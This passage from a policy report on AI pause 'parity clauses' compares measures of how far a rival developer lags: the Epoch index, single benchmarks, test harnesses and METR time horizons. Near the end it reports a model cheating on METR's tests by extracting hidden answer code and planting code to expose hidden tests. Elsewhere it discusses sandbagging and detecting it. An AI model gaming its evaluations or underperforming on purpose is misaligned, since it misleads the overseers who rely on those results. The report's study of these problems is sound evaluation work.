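The last result would make this measure of lag unusable for a releasing trigger. Two months into the pause, the rival scores 97.5. The leader reached that score two months before it stopped, which is now four months ago, so the measured lag is still four months even though half the gap in scores has closed. After four months the rival reaches 100, which the leader also reached four months earlier, so the lag still hasn't changed. Once the rival passes 100, the formula gives no value, because the leader has never scored that high. If the rival climbs more slowly than the leader did, the measured lag grows even as the rival's score approaches the leader's.

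A leader bound by such a clause would have to wait until it had lost its lead entirely. The drafter can avoid this by choosing the value in months, converting it into points on the day the pause begins, and using the gap in points from then on. A two-month lag would become a 2.5-point gap, and the trigger would fire when intended.

### Published estimates of the lag

Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model with the best closed ones on its index, day by day. UK AISI sets open-weight models cyber tasks and simulated attacks on company networks, then looks for the closed model that did about as well. CAISI makes a similar comparison for Chinese models, using tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science, mathematics and, for DeepSeek, abstract reasoning. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China by judgment and publishes no calculation for it.

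| Source and date | Comparison | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open against closed models, ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open against closed models, ECI, average from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) |
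| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | China against the United States, general capability | 4 to 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from the tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though it gives the second result less weight because it used only a few simulations. It warns that its findings support no conclusion about other capabilities. The findings also don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The trend also depends on the measure. UK AISI found a smaller cyber lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. *Open-weight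 models* reported in October 2026 that open models were 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index.

Who picks the tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* also found that, across models, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them harder to public tests. Testers can also overstate the gap if they rent an open model from an outside provider and get a degraded version. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a degraded version is less likely to explain its result.

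The definition of "caught up" can also add two months to the measured lag. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index. It uses a generous test, treating an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of those samples. If Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. This difference explains why the four-month lag appears to contradict the average gap of 8 points (90 percent confidence interval, 7 to 11). At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is 6.4 months, which is close to the lag under the stricter rule.

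The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. CAISI and UK AISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag on the day a rival's model comes out. Epoch AI averages over every day in its period, including the weeks when nobody has released a better open model. Under a daily rule, the measured lag grows by a day every day and drops when a new model appears. Under a releasing trigger, the leader could be freed from the duty on one of those days and bound again a month later, unless the clause makes release from the duty final or requires the result to last.

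Some reports give the gap in scores but not in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who put top Chinese models 3 percent behind American ones on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 percent earlier in the year. We can't convert that difference into months without knowing how fast the best score rises, and a 3 percent gap is consistent with a lag of half a year.

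A drafter who writes "five months" into a clause also needs to specify how to measure it. Open models were already within that limit by Epoch AI's main estimate in May 2026, but outside it by Epoch AI's stricter rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also outside it by CAISI's method. CAISI's approach seems the safest starting point for a clause about a country, because the developer being tested does not choose the tests and cannot see all of them in advance.

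### Catch-up time

All these figures describe a race in which both sides keep advancing. But a leader that wants to pause needs to know how long the rival would take to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. This catch-up time is 12*G*/*s* months, where *G* is the gap in points when the leader stops and *s* is the points the rival gains per year afterwards.

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It expects Chinese progress to slow as well, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by using algorithms discovered in America and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Together, these estimates imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the frontier's previous speed.

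Other sources agree that the borrowing is large. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though its report also argues for building an American alternative to Chinese models. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months, even though it estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. At Carlsmith's rate, with computing needs halving every eight months, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would need 4 × 8 = 32 months to catch up. The estimated lag is much shorter, so something besides China's own computing power must be helping, although a country's total is a poor guide to how much its best developer uses for one model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag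 could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

The one-year estimate could still be too long, because a pause in development does not remove existing models from sale. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies might have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would give the rival plenty of outputs to learn from until it caught up. The slowdown would then come mainly from the lack of new American algorithms. Nobody has observed a halt of this kind, so the forecast is untested.

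A clause can nevertheless correct the forecast once the pause begins. Suppose the rival starts 7.5 points behind, which is a six-month lag at 15 points a year. If it gains about 1.9 points in the first three months, it is improving at 7.5 points a year, and the remaining 5.6 points would take another nine months. If it gains 3.75 points, it has not slowed and would catch up in another three months. The clause could start with a cautious estimate and require a new calculation every month or two.

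### From catch-up time to a limit on delay

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and finding that nobody had a clear answer. One way to answer this is to compare the time the lead provides with the time the safety work needs, as Gan (2026) does with an economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

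Gan commits a regulator to two limits. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe in any month. The second is a development deadline, under which no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of catch-up time, and the deadline applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake at any of them. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period would last 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow at most 30 months.

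Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all of the lab's computing power, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

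The same division shows why a drafter should not confuse time lag with catch-up time. A six-month limit on delay would make the total 24 months and raise the minimum to 72 percent.

Gan also finds a policy in which the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace. Since computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a lab that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Most of the rest can keep working on safety. This policy needs productivity no more than 21 percent above the theoretical minimum. At that level, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years.

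The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements of safety research. More importantly for a parity clause, the model represents the rival only as a fixed limit of 12 months, so the rival cannot speed up, slow down or agree to stop. That limit assumes the leader has halted, but several of the rules Gan studies let the leader keep developing, which would give the rival new models to learn from. A leader that used all 12 months would have no lead left at the end. A drafter who borrows the method should subtract the lead the party wants to keep from the limit, and recalculate the limit as evidence about the rival comes in.

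### Breakout time

Parity clauses measure the distance between two developers, but a drafter could instead use breakout time to measure how far each is from danger. Breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the capability a pause permits to a gravely dangerous one, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

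The case for using breakout time is that AI helps to build better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may take much less time than the fifth before it, so a limit that looks well below that level could leave inspectors only weeks to catch a cheat. Breakout time accounts for this acceleration and can also reflect how many chips a cheat could gather. A drafter might aim for three years in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. If someone published a more efficient training method, the regulator would have to lower the permitted capability or number of chips to restore the margin, and might have to order developers to delete existing models.

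The main objection to breakout time is that it requires a forecast nobody can check. Nuclear breakout is easier to estimate because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and physicists know how much enrichment a bomb requires. With AI, nobody knows exactly which capability would be gravely dangerous or how quickly a secret project would reach it, and the only direct test would be to let a team try. Two governments could accept every benchmark result and still disagree about whether breakout would take four months or four years, and each would have a reason to favour the forecast that suited it. This problem is milder for catch-up time, because the rival's progress during a pause soon shows whether the forecast was wrong.

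Breakout time is therefore more useful for setting a limit than for judging whether someone has crossed it. The parties could agree on a forecast while they negotiate, convert it into a level on a named measure, and write that level into the clause. They would still be relying on a guess, but any dispute about the trigger would be about a test result. They could also set dates for revising the level as training methods and chip supplies changed.

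## Measuring parity by benchmark scores

Test results are easier to agree on than forecasts, and most tests of AI models are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest parity clause specifies one benchmark and a maximum gap in scores, such as five percentage points. Anyone who accepts the scores can then check whether the gap is small enough.

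But five points can represent very different distances in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. This depends largely on how hard the tasks are for the models being tested. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models sharply near that difficulty and poorly elsewhere. If they range from easy to very hard, the test covers a wider range of models, but its results are noisier because only a few questions bear on any one level. A narrow test suits a level trigger, because the drafter knows in advance which level matters, but a gap trigger needs a wide test because it has to work at whatever levels the two sides have reached.

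### How quickly single tests expire

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable.

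A five-point clause tied to Tier 4 would have failed at both the start and end of those fourteen months. At launch, a rival that solved none of the problems was only about five points behind the leader. By September 2026, any rival above 92.6 percent would have counted as level with Astra, even if Astra could solve far harder problems than those in the test.

The ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation designs to be easy for people and hard for AI, have become outdated just as quickly. In August 2025, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles of about 16 percent for xAI's Grok 4 and 9.9 percent for GPT-5. By November 2026, the best score was 95.8 percent. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to work out. Around the start of June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is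 new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a record of 1.5 percent. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7 percent.

When two models both score near the maximum on a test, their scores will be close however large the real gap in capability. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's November results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. They scored 98.5 and 97.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8 and 85.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. If they belonged to rival companies, a clause that defined parity as a gap of at most five points would be met on the older test but not on the newer one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, so a one-point difference between scores that high means little.

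### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says the ECI was created because saturation had made it harder to compare the best models by any single score. The index starts from a table of models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, others from independent leaderboards or the companies that made the models.

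Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. Suppose one has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their results on B show how the two models compare, which helps show whether A is harder than C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes this as stitching the tests together. The underlying method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

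Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, *a*(*C* − *D*) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59 percent there.

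The formula also shows how a saturated test hides a gap. In both rows below, the leader is five ECI points ahead.

| ECI of rival and leader | Expected ARC-AGI scores | Expected WeirdML scores |
|---|---|---|
| 145 and 150 | 48% and 72% | 49% and 59% |
| 160 and 165 | About 95% and 98% | About 76% and 83% |

If a clause defined parity as a score gap of five percentage points or less, neither test in the top row would trigger it. In the bottom row, ARC-AGI would trigger it but WeirdML would not, although the capability gap is the same in both rows.

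Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch AI estimates all three together. Its software generates thousands of combinations of values, and the combinations that fit the recorded scores well appear most often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these combinations, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The method allows for noise in the scores, with less noise when a model's expected score is near 0 or 100 percent. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50 percent, it is 6 points for one expected to score 90 percent. Epoch AI also treats any score above 99.9 percent as 99.9 percent. The method does not use release dates, company names or computing power.

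The resulting scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Negotiators can more easily picture a five-point gap as a quarter of the distance between those two models. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the formula being right, and no independent measurement of capability exists to check it against.

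A model also needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to enter the index. A rival that publishes few results might therefore have no ECI score, and a leader whose model scores above 90 percent on most of the tests might not have one either. A clause that relies on the index should require both sides to run their models on enough tests to qualify.

### Uncertainty and moving scores

At the start of September 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3. A trigger set to fire when the gap narrowed to five points would have missed by about 0.2 points. The 90 percent intervals were 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi, so the data were consistent with a gap well below or well above five points.

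A determining body could estimate how likely parity was by running Epoch AI's public code, which generates combinations of values that each include a capability for both models. The body could count the share of combinations in which the gap is five points or less, and the clause could require a particular share. Comparing the two intervals does not show this likelihood, because errors in the two scores may be correlated.

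Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September table. Re-estimation can also change the gap between two models. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Fable 5 entered the index in June two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, the gap was 0.8 points. If a clause between Anthropic and OpenAI had defined parity as a gap of one point or less, re-estimation could have triggered it without either company building a new model.

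Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. If it increased the distance between them from 20 points to 40, every gap would double, and a clause that defined parity as a gap of a fixed number of points would require the rival to come twice as close.

Manifold's betting question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is settled by the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method or its set of benchmarks. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person who settles the bet may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous. An ambiguous outcome is tolerable in a bet but not in a parity clause, because a developer has to know whether to stop training. The parties to a pause could instead archive the index's code, data and scale on the day they sign, and use that version until they agree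 on another.

### Private tests and narrower measures

In its proposals for slowing frontier AI development in the United States, the AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure capability with something like the ECI, ideally with private benchmarks added to make the measure harder to game. Auditors would also see results for models that companies had not released. The project wants these measurements mainly to adjust limits on how companies use their computing power, but a parity clause would need much the same system.

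Anthropic already has a version of the index that includes private tests. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A rival therefore could not settle a parity dispute by comparing its public ECI with Anthropic's internal one. Private tests would help only if the same tester ran them on both sides' models.

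The AI Futures Project also suggests concentrating on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. This could change whether two companies count as being at parity. Leodex reported that Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, against 58.6 percent for its OpenAI rival. The two companies were almost level on the ECI but about 22 percentage points apart on programming. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this kind of problem by estimating four separate skills for each model. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills.

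A general index suits a clause about overall competitive position, because no single weakness determines the score. If the parties fear one capability, a narrower index is better, since a rival could match the leader at that capability and still lag on the general index. But a narrower index uses fewer tests, so its scores are noisier. Epoch AI will calculate one from as few as two benchmarks.

### One model, two scores on the same day

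A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. On 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

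Suppose a rival had scored 60 percent, and a clause defined parity as scores within five points of each other. The rival would be at parity with Astra's Standard score, where the gap is 2.7 points, but not with its Provider Adapter score, where the gap is 39.9 points. If the rival earned its 60 percent with the Standard harness, only the first comparison is fair. But if the clause specified only a "score on ARC-AGI-3", each side could choose the figure it preferred.

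Journalists made a similar mistake at the launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with a different harness, the Standard one. With the same harness for both models, the gap was 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

Requiring the same harness for both sides makes the comparison fair, but ARC Prize's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol show how much the choice of harness still matters.

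| Test | Astra | Sol | Gap in points | Parity at five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 1.0 | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 85.8% | 10.0 | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3% | 54.9% | 15.4 | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 100.0% | 98.2% | 1.8 | Yes |

With the Provider Adapter, both models reach the test's ceiling and the gap between their scores almost disappears. With the Standard harness, their scores stay in the range where the test can distinguish the models.

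The Standard harness has the advantage of treating every developer alike. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI's rivals cannot use the adapter that produced Astra's top score. However, the score with the adapter is closer to what the model can do in practice. TNW found that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to none, so the Standard score left out a lot of ability that a user could easily obtain. A clause meant to catch dangerous capability should take that ability into account.

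For a parity trigger, a common harness seems better, because otherwise a company could widen or narrow the measured gap by changing its own software. Testers could also run each model with its developer's best harness and use those results for any separate danger limit. They should archive the common harness, because even a small edit to it could affect the scores. Around June 2026, for example, ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt for ARC-AGI-3 to invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next.

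The index has the same problem, because Epoch AI combines results from different testers, who may have used different harnesses. In discussing its method, Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing among the improvements the field still needs. A determining body would do better to run every test itself than to collect others' published scores.

Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, causes similar disputes. According to Zvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but at a slightly lower setting it ties with its rivals with a score of 62. A drafter could let each side use its best setting or cap the spending on each task. The cap matters more if one side's model is much more expensive to run.

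Testers also have to decide how to score a model that does not complete every task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) pointed out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because a fallback model had taken over from Fable.

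Those nine tasks could determine whether a five-point clause is triggered. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on the test. OpenAI claims a 5.2-point improvement since then, so if these figures use the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5 percent and Fable 59 percent. Full marks on the missing tasks would raise Fable's score to 62 percent and narrow the gap to 2.5 points, while zero would lower its score to 54.6 percent and widen the gap to 9.9 points.

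### Errors in the tests

Even a carefully written benchmark can contain many errors. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's finding that 42 percent of FrontierMath problems needed correction. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. They could have set off a level trigger by moving a rival's score past the fixed value, even though its model had not changed. A gap trigger would be less exposed, although corrections can change the distance between two models without changing their order.

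Errors in a benchmark can affect the gap between models' scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent, about 82 tasks, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Digital Applied (2026) listed Fable 5 at 95.0 percent in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 at 82.6 percent. That difference is 62 tasks, so the 82 faulty ones could account for all of it.

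Fable's score is suspicious. It solved 475 tasks, but only 418 are outside the faulty group, so it must have passed at least 57 tasks with bad checks. This doesn't prove cheating, because the checks may accept some correct solutions and reject others. But OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has reported faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro too, which is a reason for some caution about the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on that test.

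Training on the test can give a model a high score without the skill the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by reporting the best scores only on tasks it keeps partly or wholly private.

A developer may also want a low score, for example if a rival's progress would require both sides to stop. The AI Futures Project thinks an independent tester could usually detect deliberate underperformance. The tester would train the model further on the relevant tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and have automated auditors check whether the developer had trained the model to do badly.

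### What a benchmark clause must fix in advance

A usable clause might require an independent tester to run each side's most capable model, released or not, on a named set of private tests, with the same harness and the same spending limit. The tester would then calculate both scores with the archived edition of the index, and parity would exist if the gap were five points or less. Drafters should settle the remaining details before anyone sees a result, because afterwards each side will know which choices favor it.

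The clause needs to give a figure for the spending limit. ARC Prize had a $10,000 limit for testing Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but the test exceeded it, and the organisation decided to cap the cost of each game in future. Three months later, it spent about $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness. If a clause had kept the old limit, the money might have run out before the test measured Astra's full capability, and a rival might have appeared to catch up.

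The clause must also specify which model represents the leader. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. Naming one model or company is therefore as risky for the leader's side as for the rivals. It is safer to use the highest score on the leader's side on the test date.

The tester should treat missing tasks the same way for both models. Removing a task from both scores is fairer if the test software broke down, but counting it as a failure is better if the model refused, since otherwise a developer could improve a score by having its model refuse the hardest tasks. If someone finds an error in a question, the tester should correct it and rescore both models before making another decision.

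If the parties insist on a single test, they should also agree on the range in which its scores count. Epoch AI's limits of 10 and 90 percent are a reasonable starting point. Under that rule, FrontierMath Tier 4 could not have shown parity in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent, or in September 2026, when it was 97.6 percent. ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter could not have shown parity between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol either. With the Standard harness, the test would still have been valid and shown a gap of 15.4 points.

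## Measuring parity by the length of tasks a model completes

Task length appears to avoid two problems with benchmark scores. A five-point gap on a benchmark has no meaning outside the test, and the score cannot rise above 100 percent. With task length, a negotiator who knows nothing about the test can understand the difference between a model that completes software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours and one that can manage only four-hour tasks. Task length also has no fixed maximum, because someone can always write a longer task.

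METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The paper defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures human working time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for eight hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

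### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight has a length of four hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

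It then runs the model six to eight times on each task and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, the same S shape that Epoch AI uses for its index. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

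A March analysis by METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. The slope is therefore about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed at 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples of task groups, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve to each sample. The spread of the results gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

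### Converting a ratio into months

If horizons double every *T* months, a rival with horizon *R* lags a leader with horizon *L* by *T* × log₂(*L*/*R*) months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a rival with half the leader's horizon is one doubling, or four months, behind.

The doubling time depends on the year the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

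| Rival's horizon | Lag at 89 days | Lag at four months | Lag at 131 days | Lag at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the leader's | 0.9 months | 1.3 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
| Half the leader's | 2.9 months | 4.0 months | 4.3 months | 6.4 months |
| A quarter of the leader's | 5.8 months | 8.0 months | 8.6 months | 12.9 months |

If a clause defined parity as a lag of three months or less, a rival with half the leader's horizon would be at parity under the 89-day doubling time but not under any of the others. A recent rate is the better choice because a lag of a few months covers only recent progress. But the 89-day figure is based on the shortest period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

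A drafter can avoid reopening this argument at every test by converting the chosen lag into a ratio of time horizons once and writing that ratio into the clause. If horizons double every four months, a two-month lag means the rival's horizon is 71 percent of the leader's.

A ratio also removes some errors in the human times. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the leader's and rival's horizons change together and their ratio stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a trigger set at a fixed horizon of 16 hours could fire when the rival's true horizon was anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

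Changing the tasks can also change the ratio. With Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. At four months per doubling, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.3 months to 2.3. Under the three-month clause, the two models would have been at parity on the new tasks but not on the old ones.

The testing software also affects the results. METR ran its original tasks with an older and a newer set of software. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes with the older software and 78 with the newer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 and 164. The lag between the two models was 1.5 months with the older software and 4.3 with the newer. Much of that difference may be noise, but o3 did significantly better with the older software.

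### Three models that METR could not clearly rank

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

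| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

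Under METR's usual rule, Sol and Opus 4.6 are the easiest pair to declare equal. Their horizons differ by 6 percent, or about ten days of progress if horizons double every four months. But Sol is about ten months ahead if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and at least 18 months ahead if the tester accepts them.

A clause between OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compare Sol with Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two Anthropic models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* judged Sol's 11.3 hours less impressive than Mythos's result. On those figures, Sol is at least two months behind. METR gives only a minimum for Mythos, so nobody can show that the lag is less than three months, or any other limit. The intervals for Sol and Mythos overlap from 8.5 to 40 hours, so the two models could also be equal. The intervals for Mythos and Opus 4.6 overlap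 too, so the test cannot clearly separate two models from the same company.

Overlap is weak evidence of parity when the intervals are this wide. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval for Opus 4.6, taken from METR's website, that spans a factor of 13, or nearly 15 months of progress. It also quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

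Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to struggle with the same tasks. Even so, one of the original paper's main authors thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best, according to a January note on the method's limits (METR 2026). METR currently calculates each model's interval separately. For a parity clause, the tester should use the same resampled tasks for both models and calculate an interval for the ratio.

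METR does not regard any of Sol's three results as a "robust measurement" of its capabilities. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. The clause must also specify how to treat cheating. Counting it as failure makes a model that cheats look less capable, which could delay an activating trigger. METR thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. The safest rule is for the tester to close the loophole and run the task again for both models.

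### The longest tasks set a ceiling

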